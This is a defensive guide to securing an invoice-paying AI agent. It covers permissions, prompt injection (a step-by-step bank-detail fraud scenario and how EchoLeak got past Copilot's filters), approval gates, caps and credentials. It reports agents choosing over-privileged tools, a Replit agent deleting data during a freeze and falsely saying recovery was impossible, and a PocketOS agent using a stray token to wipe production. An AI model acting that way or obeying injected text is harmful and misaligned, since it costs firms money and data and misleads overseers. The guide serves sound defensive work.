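Before a payment agent starts a job, the firm should withhold the tools that the job can't need, and the firm's systems should then check the values in each call. Someone has to maintain every rule, and each check adds a little delay, but the delay hardly matters at 40 payments an hour.

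Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible arrangement for agents with varied work. The agent starts with little access and requests more for a limited time. Each request draws on a budget, with more powerful permissions using more of it, and the software shows the model the amount in advance. In their illustration, a coding assistant fixes a build with six minutes of write access, instead of the 20 it would have held if it had requested access at the outset. They chose these numbers to explain the idea, so the example is not evidence that it works. They and Mauro Vallati have since tested one part of the proposal, whether models use less power when they can see how powerful each tool is.

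### When a less powerful tool would do

An agent may have several permitted tools for the same job. An invoice agent, for example, could have one tool that looks up a single order and another that runs any query on the whole purchasing database, which an administrator added for difficult cases. If the look-up times out, the agent can try again or use the tool with broader access.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used 544 simulated scenarios to test whether agents choose tools with broader privileges than a task needs. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had limited privileges and three had broader ones. The limited tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a failure when an agent used a broader tool before trying all three limited ones.

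Of the 11 models tested, six used unnecessary privilege in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B was worst at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in another 13 after trying one limited tool, and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One Qwen model became much safer on a standard test of harmful tasks, but its rate of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

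Newer models may do better than these, but the wide spread in these models' results is another reason to rerun tests after a model change.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool showing how powerful it was. On Qwen3.5-397B, the failure rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the label mostly delayed the use of broader tools. The agent tried each limited tool once and then used a broader one, so the share of scenarios in which it used a broader tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Adding an instruction to prefer minimum permissions and retry failed tools cut that share to 39.3%, and the share of tasks the agent completed without a broader tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

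Caution can also leave work unfinished. Without labels or instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a broader tool in just 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is a good way for an agent that pays bills to fail, although a clerk then has to finish the job.

Parkinson and colleagues think labels can easily be added to enforcement but can't replace it. Even in its best case, the Qwen3.5-397B agent used a tool it didn't need in about 40% of scenarios. A firm that doesn't want the invoice agent to query the whole database should remove the tool that allows this and have a person handle the difficult cases.

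### Permission questions and the evidence for them

The vendor's written answers settle few of these questions, because the firm controls many of the settings. Most of the evidence comes from tests on a copy of the payment system. In each test, the refusal should come from the system that holds the money or data, because a refusal by the model shows only what it did on one occasion.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
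|---|---|
| Whose access does the agent use in each system? | A list of every connection, with the account behind it and the person responsible |
| How much can that access reach beyond the task? | An export of the agent's permissions, set beside the short list the task needs |
| Can someone with few rights use the agent to get more? | A test in which a warehouse worker asks for a payment and for bank details, and the firm's systems refuse both |
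| Whose authority applies when the agent starts itself? | A written delegation from a named member of staff, with a date for renewal |
| Does the payment system check the payee and the amount? | Test calls with the agent's own token, one for £5,001 and one to an account not on file, both of which fail |
| What does the agent do when a tool fails? | A record of the tools it used after deliberate time-outs, repeated after each model change |
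| Can a sub-agent gain access or extra volume? | A test in which a read-only sub-agent requests a payment and fails, and several payment sub-agents together stop at 40 an hour |
| Does a permission change affect a job already running? | The time from removing a permission in the middle of a job to the first refused call |
| How often do the limits block legitimate work? | A count of wrongly refused jobs from a trial on the firm's own invoices |

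## Tools, browsing and instructions hidden in content

Permissions determine which payments the invoice agent can make, but its choice among them depends on the text in its prompt, and people outside the firm write much of that text. A supplier's email, a web page or a tool's description can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that the model follows as if it came from the firm.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

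Most business software keeps commands and data apart. When a clerk types a supplier's name into a well-built accounts package, the program sends the database a fixed command with the name in a separate slot, and the database never runs the name as a command. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's email in the same prompt, with no separate slot for data.

Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text that arrives through a tool. This makes the model less likely to obey an outsider but can't rule it out, because the model learned this tendency from examples and an attacker can search for wording the examples didn't cover.

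Filtering out the instructions is hard too. Emails to an accounts department often contain legitimate instructions (pay by Friday, quote this reference, use our new address), and an agent that ignored them all would be useless. Whether "use our new address" is an attack depends on who sent it, which the wording may not reveal.

Wei and Xiong describe an injected instruction as data attempting to act as authority. They argue that the system that authorises actions has to deal with it, because making the model harder to fool may never be enough. OpenAI similarly conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

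### From a supplier's email to a wrong payment

Suppose the payment system pays only the account on file for each supplier, but the agent can edit supplier records, a permission it gained in its fifth month. An attacker has broken into a real supplier's mailbox and found an order the firm hasn't paid for yet.

1. The attacker sends an invoice for £4,600 that matches the order. A note in the attachment, written to look like routine accounts procedure, asks for a change to the supplier's bank details.
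2. The agent opens the email, and the vendor's software adds the message and the attachment to the prompt.
3. The model requests the purchase order, which agrees with the invoice.
4. The model treats the note as part of the job and requests a change to the supplier's record. The records system finds a valid token with permission to edit records, so it makes the change.
5. The model requests the payment. The payment system compares the payee with the account on file, which is now the attacker's, and releases £4,600.
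6. The agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

Criminals were sending accounts clerks false bank details long before AI agents existed. A suspicious clerk might phone the supplier, but an agent will do so only if someone has built that step. An attacker can also put these details in hidden text on a web page that the agent opens while looking up the supplier, where a person wouldn't see them.

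Removing the record-editing tool would stop this fraud, but the sender could still use the same email to ask the agent to pay early, or to find out what other suppliers charge and send the answer outside the firm.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. If a system has all three, an attacker can steal the private data by putting an instruction in the content that makes the system send it out.

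The invoice agent meets all three conditions. It reads confidential emails and orders, strangers can write to its mailbox, and its web searches leave the firm. It could leak data even without a tool for sending email. Opening a web page sends the page's full address to whoever runs the site, so the agent could reveal a price by including it in the address. It could also reveal data in a payment reference, which the payee receives.

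A sensible design rule is that no agent should have all three unless a person supervises it. The invoice agent can't do its job without reading invoices and orders, so the outgoing route is the one to remove. The firm could replace open web search with a look-up in an official company register and let the agent reply to suppliers only with fixed templates. The agent would then find less background information on new suppliers, but a clerk could look that up when adding them.

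The firm has to apply the rule to groups of agents that work together as well as to each agent alone. If an agent that reads email passes its notes to another that browses the web, the pair meets all three conditions.

The rule doesn't prevent wrong payments. The £4,600 fraud needed only outside content and a write action, and no confidential data left the firm. For write actions, the firm needs a check that the outside content can't influence, such as comparing the payee with a record the agent can't edit.

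### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by emailing an employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the flaw.

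When an employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve an email that an attacker had sent earlier, along with other relevant material. The model would then follow the instructions in the email and put sensitive information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

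The attack could reach anything in the model's prompt, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Copilot retrieves only what the employee has permission to open, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes, so the possible loss depended on which employee's Copilot the attacker targeted.

Microsoft had reasonable defences, but researchers found a way past all of them. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, lists a filter for prompt injections, a step that removed outside links, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The filter missed the email because the email's instructions appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The link remover missed some link formats, and the browser rule allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

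Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report. The public record of the flaw, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, followed on 11 June. It includes an assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA, which found no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Aim Security rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything.

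Customers could also have done little earlier. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such flaws, so it has a reason to stress this, but Microsoft did make the repair on its own side. Until then, even customers with perfect settings were exposed. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products, so this was not an isolated case.

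### Tools as suppliers

The company behind a tool can influence the agent even if the agent never uses the tool. The prompt includes every available tool's description, so whoever writes a description writes part of the prompt. A tool's results also become part of the prompt, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send potentially arbitrary instructions back to the model through them.

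The same agencies describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. An engineer in a hurry might connect the malicious tool by mistake, or an agent that can search for tools might select it. Agents also select tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which gives even honest tool makers a reason to exaggerate.

The operator of the purchase-order server could change a tool after the firm approves it, by rewriting its description or altering what it does while keeping its name and inputs the same. The agent would then keep using the changed tool, though the firm had approved only the earlier version.

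An attacker may also break into an honest company's server. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a firm adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent, gives it broad access and doesn't review its privileges properly. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent's account-management functions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

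Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, 40.55% of which offered tools without any authentication. Some of these may hold only public information and not need a login. A more worrying result comes from 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard behind the printing-service example, all of which had at least one authentication flaw. The researchers counted 325 flaws in total. A large accounting supplier may well do better than the average public server, but the firm shouldn't assume that a server is secure because it has a login page.

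### Controls on the tool list

Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created over about 15 months, in public MCP repositories. No firm can vet that many tools, so the practical approach is to block every tool by default and approve the few the agent needs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, and a registry of outside components. For the invoice agent, each registry entry could record the tool's exact address, the company that runs it, the approved version, the permissions it needs and the staff member who approved it. The exact address protects against look-alike tools, as long as software outside the model enforces the list.

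Keeping a tool at a fixed version works well for software the firm runs itself, because the firm can keep the old copy until someone has checked the new one. It works less well for a tool on another company's server, since the operator can change the code without changing the address. The firm can save a copy of the approved description and inputs, compare it with the current ones every time the agent connects, and block the tool if anything differs. That catches a rewritten description but not a hidden change in behaviour, so the firm also needs notice of changes from the operator and regular test calls.

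A reviewer should read each tool description before approving it. The description of an order look-up tool should explain what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The reviewer should reject it if it includes instructions to use this tool first, or instructions on what to do with information from other tools. The agencies suggest a standard format without persuasive language, and the firm could go further by writing the descriptions itself.

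### Separating reading from acting

Controls on tools don't stop an injection in an ordinary email. The agencies also recommend dividing the work among agents with clear roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". The firm could split the invoice agent this way:

1. A reading agent opens one email at a time. It has no web access and no payment tool.
2. It returns only a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number, an amount and a date.
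3. Ordinary software checks the format of each field and discards everything else.
4. An acting agent, which never sees the email, uses those fields to look up the order and request a payment.

An attacker can still fool the reading agent, but its output has no field that could carry a request to change bank details. The attacker could make the agent report £4,600 for a £460 order, but the payment system would refuse the payment because it exceeds the order amount. This separation of reading and acting agents fails if someone adds a free-text "notes" field, because the attacker's words could then reach the acting agent.

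It also makes the agent less capable. Suppliers write things like "this covers both March orders" or "please deduct last month's credit", which don't fit into five fields. Those invoices would have to go to a clerk.

Policy checks outside the model can add protection where a complete split isn't practical. Surapani and colleagues argue that whether a tool call is allowed should depend on both the source of the content behind the request and whose authority the agent has. For example, the firm's systems could refuse any change to a supplier record once the agent has read outside text during the job.

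This requires software that tracks where text came from, even after the model has summarised it. The safest assumption is that outside text has influenced everything the model writes after reading it. But every invoice job begins with outside text, so blocking all later write actions would block every payment. The firm would have to allow payments whose payee comes from its own records and whose amount the order supports.

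Buyers may struggle to find all of this in one product. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their own design, which covers permissions, plans, delegation, the flow of data, and changes during a task. They found strong solutions to individual parts but no system that covered all five, and they haven't measured how their own design performs in use.

### Measured success rates

The table below covers Anthropic's models because the company publishes unusually detailed test results. These models aren't necessarily the weakest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in the same tests, run by the security company Gray Swan. The other figures come from VentureBeat and The Decoder reports on Anthropic's 2026 models.

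| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Same | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Same | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
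| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Same, with added safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in one environment and most succeeded in another, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's single figure for its model. The buyer needs a figure for an agent that reads email and makes payments.

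Models have improved quickly. In browser tests, Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 scenarios. By the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports similar or better results on every injection test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that 2.87% of attacks through outside content succeeded against OpenAI's model, or about one in 35. A buyer would need to know how many attempts OpenAI allowed before comparing this figure with those in the table.

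A new model can also be worse in one respect. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), Opus 5.5 is less resistant than before to instructions in text that staff paste in. A clerk who copies a supplier's email into the chat makes the supplier's words look like the clerk's own request. Pointing the agent to the email in the mailbox would be safer.

Good results for a model may not carry over to a product built on it, partly because the vendor may not use the safeguards that the model provider tested. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents in commercial use, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits from such results.

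### Low rates over many attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5, p was 4.7%. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The measured figures are lower mainly because the chance of success varies by scenario. Attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. The formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker who repeats similar attempts, but one who learns from each failure could do better than it predicts.

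Even the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan tests, 2.0% after 15 attempts, is a problem at scale. It works out at about 0.13% per attempt. If a criminal sent one such email to each of 1,000 firms with similar agents, the chance that at least one would work would be roughly three in four. Each email costs almost nothing to send, and a single success could be worth £5,000.

A firm can reduce its risk by limiting the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a filter or a payment check catches a suspicious email, the firm can block the sender and hold similar messages for a clerk to review, so the attacker doesn't get another 99 tries. Fraudsters also learn less from failure than testers do, because they may see only that no money arrived.

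### The cost in unfinished work

A defence that refused every email would block all emailed injections, but it would also stop the agent from paying emailed invoices. A firm therefore needs the vendor to report both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate jobs the agent still finishes with the defences switched on. Tight permissions disrupted legitimate work in Noyan's experiment, but that experiment didn't test injection defences, which could disrupt invoice processing much less or much more.

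The firm can measure how much the defences reduce the agent's output by running the same old invoices with and without them. Suppose the agent completes 285 of 300 without the defences and 261 with them. The difference is 24 invoices, or 8% of the total, which would send about three extra invoices an hour to a clerk when the agent is working at full speed. That seems reasonable for an agent that can release £200,000 in that hour, but the defences might not be justified for an assistant that only drafts meeting notes.

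### Tool-access questions and tests

The firm can check most of the answers itself with a test server, a copy of the payment system and some hostile emails of its own.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which tools can the agent call, and who runs them? | An export of the live tool list that matches the firm's registry, including addresses and versions |
| Can the agent add a tool by itself? | A test in which the agent finds an unlisted tool and software outside the model blocks the call |
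| What happens when an approved tool changes? | A test that alters one line of a description, after which the tool stays blocked until someone approves it |
| Does any agent, or group of agents, meet all three conditions for data theft? | A list of each agent's private data, outside content and outgoing routes, with a named supervisor wherever all three occur |
| Can confidential text leave through a search, a web address or a payment reference? | A made-up secret in a test order, and a check of all outgoing traffic for it after a hostile email asks for it |
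| Can an email change where money goes? | Hostile emails asking for new bank details, with a refusal from the records system each time |
| How often do injections succeed against this product? | Results for the current version in a similar setting, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use |
| How much legitimate work do the defences stop? | Completion rates on the same invoices with the defences on and off |

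## Human approval, spending limits and undo

Even a well-defended agent will sometimes make a wrong payment, so a firm can have a person check the most dangerous actions before they happen. For everything else, the firm needs limits on how much the agent can do before anyone reviews its actions, and a way to reverse the damage.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds a tool call until someone decides whether it should run. In Codex, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains, the agent works freely within set limits on files and network access and has to ask before crossing them. A gate on changes to suppliers' bank details could work like this:

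1. The model requests a change to a supplier's account number.
2. The records system stores the request and leaves the record as it is.
3. A clerk sees the old account, the new account, the email behind the request, and the unpaid orders whose money would go to the new account.
4. The clerk phones the supplier, using the number already on file.
5. If the clerk approves, the system makes exactly that change. If the clerk refuses, or nobody answers by the end of the next day, the request lapses.

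A clerk can't judge a request that reads only "Update supplier 318?" The approval screen should take its details from the tool call and the firm's own records, because an agent misled by a forged email will probably describe the change as routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the company's coding agent that follows the same principle. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not its explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

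The approval gate belongs in the firm's own system, along with the payee and amount checks, because anyone with the agent's token could skip a gate in the vendor's software.

### Which actions need approval

Claude Code's automatic check has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. A business agent most needs human approval for actions that nobody can undo, cost a lot, reach someone outside the firm, or change the agent's own access. A payment limit, for example, is effectively useless if the agent can raise it.

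Most agents take few actions that meet these conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change.

The invoice agent is different because its job is to pay invoices. Processing the £3,180 invoice took three tool calls, one of them a payment. If every irreversible action needed approval, a clerk would have to approve every invoice. The firm needs a narrower rule, such as requiring approval for the first payment to a new supplier, the first payment after a change of bank details, and any payment over £2,000.

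### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 97% of prompts, and an earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. These high rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests probably should have been approved.

The later article also reports a direct test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

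The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a clerk who answers for the firm's money may be more careful. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through quickly from the start. But even if clerks caught forged requests at several times the testers' rate, an approval step that let half of them through would be a poor main defence.

Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. In the same article, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Because Python is a general programming language, that rule lets the agent do almost anything.

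### Asking less often

Both companies now ask people for approval far less often. One method is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent's code can reach. Actions inside it need no approval because they can do little harm outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox, and a second AI agent reviews its requests to leave. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewing agent refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

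Automatic reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases in its earlier test, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have got past both.

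Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own products on coding work. When an invoice agent starts automatically after an email arrives, a reviewer has no user request to compare its actions with. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his coding but goes back to reviewing each item by hand when the work affects other teams.

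People may review better when they see a whole piece of work at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but some probably rejected them because they preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they caught. The firm could send a clerk one list of the day's proposed payments, grouped by supplier, instead of 25 separate prompts.

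Experienced users often supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. Anthropic's autonomy study found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. Supervising this way works for code because a programmer can reverse a bad edit after noticing it, but it doesn't work for payments.

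### Limits that need no person

One objection to approval gates is that they take away the reason for buying an agent. At two minutes per payment, a clerk would need 80 minutes to check the 40 payments the invoice agent can release in an hour. The firm would still save the time spent matching invoices to orders, but it would need more than one clerk to keep up with the agent.

A value cap limits how much the agent can spend in a period, and a rate limit restricts how often it can act. Neither depends on anyone's attention, but both can fail if the software miscounts. Suppose £3,000 remains in the day's budget and two sub-agents each request £2,500 at the same moment. If the payment system checks both requests before subtracting either, it pays £5,000. Wei and Xiong propose reserving the money in one indivisible step before the action runs, which would make the second request fail.

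Retries can duplicate an action. If the connection drops after the bank has paid but before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may request the payment again. The payment system should refuse a second request for the same supplier and invoice number.

In a dry run, the agent does all its work except the final write, and the software lists what would have changed. Before going live, the firm could run the agent this way for a few weeks and compare the list with what the clerks paid.

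Delayed execution gives people time to cancel. Payments approved in the morning could wait until four o'clock, for example. The delay causes little trouble when invoices are due in 30 days, but it achieves nothing if nobody checks the queue.

Backups let the firm restore deleted or altered records, provided the agent's credentials don't give it access to the copies. They matter most for agents that edit databases, while a spending cap and a delay matter more for agents that make payments. Two well-documented deletions show how these controls work or fail.

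### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, the app kept test and live data in a single database that the agent could change directly, although the team had assumed there were two databases.

After nine days of work, some database queries came back empty and the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the prompt, and the database still accepted the agent's commands.

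The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed, so a firm should have recovery instructions that don't depend on asking the agent.

Separate databases for testing and live use would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation within days, along with better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a real freeze. Giving the agent a read-only credential is a simpler way to enforce a freeze on data.

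### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account of what followed.

The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent deleted the live database with one request in nine seconds.

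The backups attached to the volume disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane announced on Monday that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps its own off-site disaster backups. PocketOS eventually got everything back, but its customers had already lost a weekend.

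A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane wrote that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower types he lists restrict a token to a workspace or project, so even a project token might have allowed a deletion within that project.

A delay would have been a more reliable protection. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee told the customer that the loss was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS incident.

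That window still has a gap, because a command can empty a database without deleting the volume that holds it. A later customer, docrocket-mad, had to ask Railway to check its disaster backups after such a command (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A firm needs its own separate backup, because a host's disaster copies may not cover every kind of loss.

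Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, and it later listed the ones it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question. In both incidents, though, clear written instructions failed to stop an agent that had the access to break them.

### The invoice agent with a cap and a second person

Suppose the firm pays about 25 invoices a day, averaging £700 each, or £17,500 in total. It caps the agent's payments at £20,000 a day and requires a second person to approve any change of bank details. On a busy day, payments that would exceed the cap wait for a clerk.

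A cap that resets at midnight reduces the worst case for an unattended weekend from £12.4 million to £80,000, because Friday evening to Monday morning touches four calendar days. If the cap applies to any 24-hour period instead, the agent can pay at most £60,000 in those 62 hours. Blocking payments outside office hours would reduce the figure to zero, and suppliers would hardly notice.

The approval rule stops the £4,600 fraud if the clerk phones the real supplier before anyone approves the change. It should also cover new suppliers, because a thief could otherwise email the agent and ask it to create a supplier with the thief's bank account. The person who requests a change shouldn't be the one who approves it, and the agent shouldn't count as either person, because otherwise one clerk's mistake could let a forged email succeed.

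The agent could still send £20,000 in a day to genuine suppliers too early or for goods that never arrived, and a dishonest supplier might refuse to return the money. Four payments of £5,000 would use up the cap in six minutes, leaving every other supplier waiting. If two people approve a false account number, the cap won't apply to the payments that staff then make to it. Neither control prevents the agent from leaking confidential prices.

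It seems better for the firm to keep the £20,000 cap, hold each day's payments until the afternoon, and have someone check the list. Lowering the cap to £10,000 would send nearly half of an ordinary day's payments by value to a clerk.

### Approval and recovery questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which actions wait for a person? | A test call of each kind, made with the agent's own token, that stays pending until someone approves it |
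| Does the reviewer see what will change? | The actual approval screen, with old and new values from the firm's records |
| Can the agent alter a request after approval? | A test that changes the account number after approval, which the system refuses |
| Do reviewers read the requests? | The number each person gets in a day, and the share of planted forgeries they refuse |
| What happens if nobody answers? | A request left overnight that lapses without running |
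| Do the caps hold under pressure? | Simultaneous payments that together exceed the cap, and a repeated payment, with the excess and the repeat both refused |
| Does every route to a deletion have the same delay? | Test records deleted through the dashboard, the API and the agent's tools, all of which the firm can restore |
| Can the agent reach the backups? | An attempt to delete a test backup with each of the agent's credentials, all of which fail |
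| How long does recovery take, and what would the firm lose? | A dated restore test, with the hours it took and the age of the restored data |

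## Where credentials are kept and how long they last

The payment system's caps and payee checks apply to anyone who presents the agent's credential, including a thief, but they don't limit what the thief can read with it. If those checks are good, the tokens for the mailbox and the purchase orders may be worth more to a thief than the payment token, because the firm hasn't limited how many emails or prices the holder can read.

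### From issue to withdrawal

The simplest credential is a static API key, a long random string that an administrator generates once and copies into the agent's settings. It works until someone deletes it, so the agent never stops because of an expired login, but nobody has a reason to remember that the key exists. Such neglect can last for years. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

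Access tokens expire, often after about an hour. A clerk won't log in every hour to keep an agent running, so the server that issues the access token, the authorisation server, can also issue a refresh token. The agent's software trades this for a new access token whenever the old one runs out. For the invoice agent's connection to the purchase-order system, the sequence could be:

1. Issue: an administrator logs in and approves read access to orders. The authorisation server sends the vendor a one-hour access token and a refresh token.
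2. Storage: the vendor encrypts both and puts them in its database.
3. Use: when the model requests order 4471, the vendor's software attaches the access token to the call.
4. Renewal: an hour later, the software sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token.
5. Withdrawal: the administrator removes the connection at the purchase-order system, and the next renewal fails.

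Some systems accept the last access token until it expires, even after a firm withdraws the agent's access, which can be a problem when the firm needs to stop the agent quickly. Withdrawing access also doesn't recover information the agent has already obtained. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that saved results can outlast the agent's access to their source.

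A stolen access token works only for what remains of its hour, but a thief who can use the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until someone notices. Short-lived access tokens therefore give little protection if the refresh token is easy to steal from the same database. One defence is rotation, in which the authorisation server replaces the refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one. If the thief renews first, the vendor's software will later present a cancelled token, which shows that two parties have copies. The server can then cut off both, but the thief has access until that happens.

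### Five places to keep a secret

| Place | Who might read it | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or the agent's memory | The model provider, anyone with access to saved conversations, and an outsider whose injected instruction makes the model repeat it | The secret itself, usually usable from anywhere |
| A configuration file or environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) | Other programs on the machine, often including the agent, and anyone with a copy of the file | Often a static key with all its permissions |
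| The vendor's database | Some of the vendor's staff, and anyone who breaks in | Tokens for many customers at once |
| A vault, which stores secrets encrypted and releases them to approved software | Any software with permission to fetch them | Whatever the hijacked software may fetch, with a record of each request |
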